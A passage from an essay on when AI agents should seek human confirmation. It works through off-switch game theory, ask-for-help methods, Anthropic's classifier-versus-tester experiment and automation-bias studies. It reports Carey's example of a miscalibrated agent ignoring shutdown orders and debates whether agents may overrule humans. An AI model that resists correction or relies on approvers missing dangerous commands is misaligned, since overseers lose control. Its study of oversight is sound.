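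In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's taste never deferred, because an agent that discards its uncertainty has no reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues interpret not deferring as disabling the off switch, which seems too strong for ordinary confirmations. An agent that deletes a folder at 99.9% confidence without asking has not stopped the principal from interrupting it.

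### An approver who makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that larger harms are easier to notice. In their version, the human can have any error rate for good actions and any other for bad ones. They represent a human who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite outcome, which Benavoli and colleagues call counterintuitive. The device makes no difference to the calculation, which needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is right, the average gain and loss, and the human's reliability in each case. With the cost of asking added, the value of acting only on a yes is

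P(right) × P(yes | right) × gain − P(wrong) × P(yes | wrong) × loss − cost of asking

The printed statement of their theorem has the wrong reliability term in the second product, but the proof has the right one.

Suppose the approver allows 97% of right deletions and refuses 14% of wrong ones. In other words, their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they refuse, is 14%. These rates are purely illustrative, and real ones have to come from experiments on people who approve machine actions. If the agent is 95% sure and treats a yes as permission to delete, asking is worth

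0.95 × 0.97 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.86 × 100 − 0.2 = −3.58

This is slightly better than deleting the folder without asking, at −4.05, but much worse than leaving it alone, at 0. Asking prevents some losses if the agent would otherwise have deleted the folder, but leads to additional deletions if it would otherwise have left the folder alone. Comparing the agent only with one that deletes without asking would miss those additional deletions.

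The agent could instead treat the yes as evidence. This approver says yes to 97% of correct deletions and 86% of wrong ones, so a yes multiplies the odds that deletion is correct by 97/86, or about 1.13. Odds of 19 to 1 become about 21.4 to 1, a probability of 95.5%. Deletion is still worth about −3.5, so the agent should leave the folder alone whatever the approver says, and asking only loses 0.2.

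The catch rate has to be far higher for asking to be worthwhile. Throughout the table, the agent's initial belief stays at 95% and the approver allows 97% of correct deletions.

| Catch rate | Agent's belief after a yes | Value of asking if a yes is permission | Value of asking if a yes is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 95.5% | −3.58 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 97.4% | −1.78 | −0.20 |
| 86% | 99.2% | +0.02 | +0.02 |
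| 95% | 99.7% | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 100% | 100% | +0.72 | +0.72 |

A yes justifies deletion once the catch rate reaches about 82%, but the gain is too small to make asking worthwhile until the rate reaches about 86%. Above 86%, the agent does the same thing whether it treats the yes as evidence or as permission. Below 82%, treating it as evidence is much safer, because the agent loses only the effort of asking.

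The weak approver's refusals are more informative than their approvals. A no lowers the agent's belief from 95% to about 80%, because this approver refuses only 3% of right deletions. A no doesn't change the decision if the agent was already going to leave the folder alone, but it could if the agent was about to delete it. At 99.5% confidence, for example, a no would lower the belief to 97.7%, and the agent would leave the folder alone. But this approver's answer is never worth the 0.2 it costs. Its value peaks at about 0.11, when the agent is just over 99% sure and undecided between deleting the folder and leaving it.

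Also, the relevant catch rate covers only the wrong deletions that the agent proposes at this level of confidence, which are mistakes the agent itself missed. An approver who would spot 90% of randomly chosen mistakes may spot far fewer of these, particularly if their only information is the agent's own description.

### When the agent's own numbers are wrong

In all these calculations, the agent uses its own probabilities to decide whether to ask. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the agent's incentive to defer disappears if its probabilities or payoffs are badly wrong. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a framework in which an agent tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

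In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. The human knows what the gamble is worth and tells the agent which to choose. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes a minus sign to a plus, so the agent mistakes the loss of 50 for a gain of 54. The faulty agent is certain that the gamble is better, so it gambles whatever the human says, even if ordered to shut down. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of all games and lowers the average by 2.5, more than the human can gain from the other games.

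If the agent is made to obey shutdown orders automatically, the average value becomes positive again, at 0.9. The human tells the agent to take the safe action and shuts it down if it gambles instead. But if the agent can bypass the point where the button works, the average becomes negative again. Carey's worked cases all involve a sign error, but he argues that a wrong prior belief could do the same damage.

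A milder version could easily happen with the folder. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the folder is a spare copy, when the evidence justifies only 95%. By its own estimate, a perfect answer would add 0.1 to the expected value and asking would subtract 0.2, so it deletes the folder without asking. At 95%, the expected value is −4.05 for deleting and 0.75 for asking. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring human approval for every permanent deletion, however confident the agent is, but the agent will then ask many questions that a well-calibrated agent would not have asked.

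Carey and the defenders of the uncertainty approach disagree about whether an agent should ever overrule a human. Carey summarises a theorem by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent with correct beliefs about the human's reward does no harm on average by departing from the human's recommendations. In the folder calculation, for example, treating the weak approver's yes as evidence led to a loss of 0.20, while obeying it led to a loss of 3.58. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that Milli and colleagues considered ignoring a mistaken shutdown order a feature, while Carey considered it a bug. Much of the dispute is about whether a designer can rely on the agent's beliefs being correct, since a shutdown button is meant for cases in which they are wrong.

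*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that such an agent respects shutdown. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the human has observed, apart from what the human wants. This last condition is hard to satisfy in practice, because the reason to ask a person is often that they know something the agent doesn't. Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time. Such an agent might let a person shut it down even if it was certain of its goal.

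### Approval as evidence and as authority

A yes can be evidence that changes how likely the agent should think it is that a second copy exists. It can also give the agent authority to act, but that authority doesn't make a second copy any more or less likely. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise lists requesting information and seeking authorisation as separate steps. It adds that an agent with more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

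An answer may provide evidence without permission, or the reverse. An assistant who copied the photographs last week can give excellent evidence that a copy exists, but may have no right to approve the deletion. The owner has that right but may have forgotten whether there is a copy. A confirmation prompt records the same "yes" from either person, without distinguishing evidence from permission.

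There is a good case for making a refusal binding even if the agent disagrees. The illustrative approver wrongly refuses 3% of correct deletions, so the average loss is less than 0.03 when the agent is 95% confident. A binding refusal also lets the principal stop an agent whose numbers are wrong. The toddler in the car is an exception, as are some cases where stopping is dangerous, but leaving a folder alone is usually safe.

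It is harder to say whether a person's approval should bind an agent that still doubts the facts. Suppose the owner of the photographs approves the deletion. The agent is now 95.5% sure that a copy exists, but it still calculates an expected loss from deleting them.

One reason to delete the folder is that the photographs belong to the principal, who may take risks with them that the agent would not. The agent may also have the wrong payoffs, because the principal might not care about these pictures. Or it may underestimate how well the principal catches mistakes. If the principal catches 95% of wrong deletions but the agent assumes 14%, the agent will refuse to delete the folder after a yes, even though deletion is then worth +0.73. An agent that reopens every approved decision would also be tiresome to use.

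The case for holding back is that the principal may have approved something different from what the agent is about to do. "Delete the spare copy?" presupposes that the folder is a spare copy, so a yes doesn't clearly cover deleting the only copy. The principal may also have assumed that the agent had already checked. If the agent knows there is a 5% chance of disaster and the principal doesn't, treating the yes as an instruction holds the principal responsible for a risk they never considered. Holding back normally means a loss of 1 here, while a wrong deletion means a loss of 100.

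A better question can resolve much of this conflict. The agent could say that it is about 95% sure another copy exists, that the deletion is permanent, and that the photographs will be lost if it is wrong. If the principal understands this and still says yes, the answer is also evidence about the payoffs. A person who accepts a 5% risk to free the space presumably thinks that losing the photographs would be at most 19 times as bad as freeing the space would be good. If so, the agent's figure of 100 was too high for this principal, and deletion is the right choice by the principal's own values.

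The agent should therefore follow the principal's yes, even if it still doubts that a copy exists, as long as the principal understands that doubt and has authority over everything at risk. If the principal has not heard about the doubt, the agent should explain it once before acting, or move the folder to the bin if that is enough for now. If the folder may contain the only copy of a colleague's work, even an informed yes is not enough, because the principal can't accept that loss on the colleague's behalf. The agent then has to find the second copy or ask the colleague.

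## Tests of agents that decide when to ask

The folder calculations took the agent's probabilities and the penalty for asking as given. Researchers have tried several ways of supplying these numbers to working agents, then tested whether the agents asked when a question was worthwhile and otherwise acted.

### Asking when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses among the five lettered options, as in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's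 score.

These scores may be poorly calibrated. KnowNo compensates with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to build a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability. The designer collects example scenarios, 400 in this study, and marks the correct step in each. For each example, the software subtracts the correct step's score from 1 to get a shortfall. If the target is 85%, the software sets its limit at the 341st smallest of the 400 shortfalls. When a new scenario of the same kind is ranked with these examples, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, so it stays within the limit at least 341 times in 401, or just over 85% of the time.

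If the limit is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. It carries out the step if only one option remains, and asks the person to choose if several do. Provided the person chooses correctly, the robot then picks the right step in at least 85% of new scenarios. (Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter limit, to be 99% confident that an unlucky set of examples had not spoiled the result.)

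The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model leaves more options in the set and the robot asks for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2-L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options labelled D and E. The chosen step was right 87% of the time with either model.

However, the guarantee is only an average over scenarios. Suppose that 95% of the folders an agent finds are spare copies, and that its model always gives "delete" a score of 0.95 and "leave alone" a score of 0.05. With a 90% target, only "delete" remains, so the agent never asks. It is right 95% of the time, which meets the target, but it deletes every folder that has no other copy. With a 99% target, both options always remain, so the agent asks about every folder. Conformal prediction can't make scores informative if they don't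 already separate safe cases from dangerous ones.

The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, that the model receives a correct description of the scene, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of its tasks. Even a modest target can require a lot of help. When a robot arm sorted food with a target of 75%, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

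Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the language model itself, with a penalty whenever the set included a wrong option alongside the right one. They report fewer requests for help than with other training methods. The cooking robot of Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asks when its uncertainty about the intended dish exceeds a threshold. Because each question is treated as an interruption, the threshold is highest just after the last question and then falls steadily to a minimum. But the robot's measure of uncertainty depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread, so for the same spread it would be no more likely to ask about an ingredient that could cause an allergic reaction than about the colour of a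 sauce.

### Scoring each question by what it could change

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, brought the stakes into the decision by having a language model estimate each part of the value-of-information formula. At each turn, their agent goes through these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each hypothesis, such as each of 15 diseases a patient might have.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed choice of answers, such as whether the patient feels sick.
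3. It predicts the answer to each question under each hypothesis, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It re-estimates the probabilities of the hypotheses as if it had received each answer, and the agent works out how good its best action would then be.
5. The agent subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest score if that score is positive, and otherwise acts.

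Dong and colleagues tested this agent in four domains. It had to identify one of 100 animals, diagnose a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and buy a product from an online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request. They combined the first two into a game of Twenty Questions with mixed stakes, in which a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. They ran the agent on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results may not carry over to the much stronger models that now exist.

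The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the alternatives' settings after seeing which worked best, while the new method needed no tuning. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on the mixed game at a cost of 0.01 per question. The totals correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis.

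| Method | Animals right | Questions per animal | Diagnoses right | Questions per diagnosis | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 76% | 11.8 | 78% | 8.1 | 14.14 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 | 11.49 |
| Always ask 20 (10 for diagnoses) | 87% | 20 | 78% | 10 | 14.40 |

The value-of-information agent beat the best confidence threshold, 14.14 to 11.49, but narrowly lost to an agent that always used all its questions. On average, that agent's extra questions about each animal cost 0.08 and raised the expected payoff by 0.11, so the value-of-information agent had stopped too early. This may be because it looks only one question ahead and can miss a question that is useful only with a follow-up. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 9.07, against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. The count of 18 out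 of 20 presumably includes small shortfalls as matches.

The two clear losses came with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same game. The method won by 1.36 at a cost of 0.05, but lost by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only when a question's value exceeds its cost should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models were less well calibrated on diseases than on animals.

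One pair of games shows how the stakes change the value-of-information agent's behaviour. When guessing an animal, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence, while the threshold rule asked seventeen and made the same correct guess. In the patient's case, the threshold rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation.

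### When the answer arrives

An agent may ask a good question too late to use the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by controlling when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks with part of the instructions missing, turned off the agent's ability to ask, and supplied the missing part as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. For comparison, they also ran each task with complete instructions and without ever supplying the missing part. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on one of the three benchmarks.

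The missing information could be the goal, an input such as which data to use, a limit the agent must respect, or background knowledge. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs).

| Missing piece | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
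| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. The benefit of learning missing inputs declined more gradually, partly because an agent can find some of them by exploring. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents need the goal so early on MCP-Atlas because these tasks usually have one correct approach, and a wrong start uses up most of a short run.

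Their abstract states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no clarification, but the figures don't support this as a general rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information raised the success rate from 46% to 71% even when given at the latest point tested, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already changed. The samples are also small. On MCP-Atlas, the steep fall in success when goal information came later is based on 18 pairings of a task and a model, of which 14 succeeded with the early message and seven with the latest. The third benchmark, a simulated company, was so hard that agents with complete instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time, so it provides little evidence about timing.

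Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each at the simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer tasks (3% compared with 11%). The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that asking more is harmful.

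These results matter for confirmation because an agent asks for it only after choosing an action. If the user of the folder agent wanted only old installers removed, refusing to confirm the deletion would still save the photographs. But by then the agent may have spent most of its run comparing photo folders, which a question at the start would have avoided.

### Several agents and one person

A question also takes up the person's attention, which another agent may need. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that send questions to the same person, such as a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can send the person a question at any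 point. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer first.

Repeated searching becomes less promising because each failure suggests that the records don't contain the answer. If p is the initial probability that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance of success after k failures is

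q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The chance falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% with each failure. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for a reply and 1 for each period of delay. If the person is available half the time, an agent with nothing else to do waits two periods for a reply on average, so finding the answer itself avoids an average penalty of 3. Searching while it waits is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures.

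An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without, because it can do that work while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often therefore isn't necessarily using the person's time badly.

Deciding which question the person should answer first is harder. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that sets each agent's priority from its own task alone is always optimal. In their counterexample, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there, and only the person can resolve task C. The figures are expected total costs, so lower is better.

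| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

The best order for answering A and B reverses when C joins the queue, even though neither task has changed. With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, because it is urgent and delaying B does little harm. Once C arrives, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

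An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then calculates how much the total penalty rises when the two tasks in a pair share a person instead of having one each. For example, suppose that two tasks can't proceed without the person, who is available half the time, and that each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two more periods on average, so sharing the person raises the penalty by 2. The policy adds up the penalties for the single tasks and the increases for all the pairs, and uses the total to choose the next step for every agent.

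Over 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at most 1.87% above. Its average cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of this advantage comes from planning each agent's searches and questions sensibly. The policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that did this but ignored the other agents, although the difference reached 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

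The policy requires estimates of how likely the records are to hold an answer and how often the person is available. Wrong estimates raised the cost only slightly on average, but in one case it rose to about 10% above the optimum.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks under the policy's direction. The language model made no mistakes in 640 choices of supplier, so this test covers the scheduling but not how well an agent recognises that it needs help. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the one that ignored other agents. That figure is very uncertain because there were only ten sets of tasks and the standard deviation was 27.2%, but it is close to the 9.4% that the study's mathematical model predicts.

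### The people who answer

Most of these studies used an artificial person, and the answers were usually correct by design.

| Study | Source of the answers | Treatment of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A simulated person with fixed food preferences in the sorting test | Assumes faithful help in every experiment |
| Dong and colleagues | No human participants reported | No test with unreliable users reported |
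| Gulati and colleagues | The missing text itself, or a simulated user who supplies it | Every answer is true |
| Wang, Liu and Wang | A script that returns the true requirement | Every answer is correct, though it may come late |

Assuming that users always answer correctly is a reasonable way to test an agent's timing, because user error can't then cause a bad result. But it probably exaggerates how much asking would help in practice. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the robot asked in 67% of cases and planned correctly in 87%. If the person chose wrongly one time in ten, the rate of correct plans could fall to about 80%, below the 85% target. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent asked about 12 questions. If users answered 5% of them wrongly, about 45% of games would contain at least one false answer.

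The simulated users may also be less helpful than real ones in some ways. Gulati and colleagues' simulated user supplies only the missing detail, while a real person might add, "and leave the drafts alone too". But a real person who left out a detail may not have decided on it yet. The penalty for interrupting the user is artificial as well. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is the first or the twentieth, and describe this as a simplification that research with users should refine.

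More importantly for confirmation, none of these studies measures a catch rate. Their agents mostly ask for missing information, and a person who isn't paying attention may respond differently to a request for approval. When asked "Which bowl?", an inattentive person still has to pick one and may happen to pick the right one, the plastic bowl. If the agent instead asked "Put the metal bowl in the microwave?", an automatic yes would be wrong.

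## Experiments with people who approve or override machines

Confirmation prevents harm only if approvers refuse wrong proposals. In the folder example, when the agent was 95% sure, asking was worthwhile only if the approver would refuse at least about 86% of wrong deletions. Researchers have measured how often people catch mistakes by planting errors and recording who noticed them. The rates vary widely with the task, but most are far below 86%.

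### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic also gave these commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

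The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and it suggests that people are worst at catching the mistakes a system most needs them to catch. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

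Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The approver in the earlier folder calculations, who refused 14% of wrong deletions, was close to the average tester. If a late-session approver refuses 5% of wrong deletions and 3% of right ones, their approval raises the agent's confidence that a deletion is right from 95% to only 95.1%.

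### How far the result carries

With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The design raises larger doubts. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It built the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest cases for such a tool. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 937 successes amount to far fewer than 937 independent tests.

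The testers had no files of their own to lose. Some may have approved a dangerous command because they assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment mattered. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read a prompt, and they know which folders are valuable. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic says the planted command came "partway through" a session but doesn't say whether its position was random. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, they might have approved the command just as readily at the start. Random placement would only partly solve this, because testers with short sessions could never see the command late.

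The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. This gap matters less for the folder because, at 95% confidence, an approver who misses 11% of wrong deletions lets through an expected loss of only 0.55. Leaving aside the burden of asking, such an approver would be useful even if they allowed only 58% of right deletions. But a folder with "spare" in its name doesn't look clearly dangerous, so the classifier might miss far more than 11% of mistakes like that one.

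Outside comment has so far been more sympathetic than critical. In a blog post that comments on Anthropic's results without replicating them, Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. He pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

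### A kinder test

In an independent experiment with a different design, people checked an agent's actions much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them.

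The 34 participants who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their choices depended heavily on the action. Thirty let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, while a shell command takes some skill to read. The study took only about 11 minutes. Also, 39% of the proposed actions were excessive, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious.

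Yan's figure may understate how well people noticed the problem, because someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have seen that nobody had asked for it and decided they wanted it anyway. Still, deleting the folder whenever an approver with these rates said yes would be worth about −1.3, which is better than deleting without asking (−4.05) but worse than leaving the folder alone.

### Ignoring a reliable gauge

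The approvers in both experiments depended on what the prompt told them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simulated flight task to test whether people do better when they can check the machine against a reliable source. The psychologist Linda Skitka also describes the task in a report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

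Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. Following a false instruction is a commission error, and the aided students did this 65% of the time, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that the instruction was wrong. Almost a quarter of them followed all six false instructions. Omission and commission errors are the two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it doesn't flag.

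Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was right 88 times. The unaided group did better only where the aid failed. A designer could reasonably choose to use the aid if all errors were equally serious, but not if it tended to fail on the events that mattered most.

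Commission errors correspond to approving a wrong proposal. Omission errors are more relevant to agents that ask only when they are in doubt, because a principal may take the agent's silence to mean that nothing needs checking. The students were steering throughout, so someone with no other task might check more, but many approvers have other work when a prompt appears.

### Why rare mistakes get through

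People miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts show the same effect in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than in that session. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

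The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people decide sooner that nothing is there, look at fewer objects, and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, because rarity should affect how people weigh evidence. Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is wrong, and an approver notices something odd that is ten times as common in wrong requests as in right ones. The chance that this request is wrong is still only about 1%. If approving a right request gains 1 and approving a wrong one loses 100, the expected gain and loss are almost equal. If the loss were 10,000, as with a company's customer database, the approver should clearly refuse. The danger is that approvers who form a habit on hundreds of harmless requests may follow it when the stakes are much higher.

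Habituation is a separate mechanism, in which people stop attending to a prompt because they have seen so many like it. Fatigue adds to this inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A tester who has just approved 50 safe commands has learned that danger is rare, become used to the prompt and perhaps grown tired. Any of these could explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

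A proper test of whether rarity is the main problem would vary the share of dangerous prompts while keeping their number constant. Yan's experiment did roughly this by raising the share of excessive actions. In a second group, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions, so participants saw ten prompts, seven of which were excessive. If rarity were the main problem, this group should have blocked more of the excessive actions than the group that saw all 18 prompts. It blocked 53.9% of them, slightly fewer than the other group. However, excessive actions were common in both groups, so the result is only weak evidence about prompts that are dangerous once in a thousand times.

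Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger by reading the command, and the students could have looked at the gauges. An approver who sees only "Delete the spare copy?" has no comparable independent information, and paying closer attention wouldn't supply it. Catch rates from these experiments may therefore overstate how often people would catch mistakes that the prompt doesn't reveal, even if they understate how much people care for their own files.

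### When a person lowers the average

Similar questions arise when people make decisions with a machine's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

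| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. But at classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

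An update covering newer experiments with generative AI found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a g of +0.53 against humans alone and −0.35 against the better of humans or AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits, so individual figures may contain errors. But the update shares almost no studies with the original, so their agreement is more persuasive.

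Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a strict test. If the human and the AI are about equally good, chance partly decides which scores higher in an experiment, so picking the higher scorer afterwards makes the baseline slightly too high. This probably doesn't explain the large loss where the AI was clearly better.

Asking a person can still be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, because these averages don't reflect the size of each loss. Suppose an agent is right about 99% of folders, and an approver refuses 60% of wrong deletions and 3% of right ones. The share of correct outcomes falls from 99% to 96.6% because the approver blocks more right deletions than wrong ones. But the expected value per folder rises from −0.01 to +0.56, not counting the burden of asking. The meta-analyses give reason not to assume that adding a person improves accuracy, but they don't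 show whether a person should approve irreversible actions.

### What improves checking

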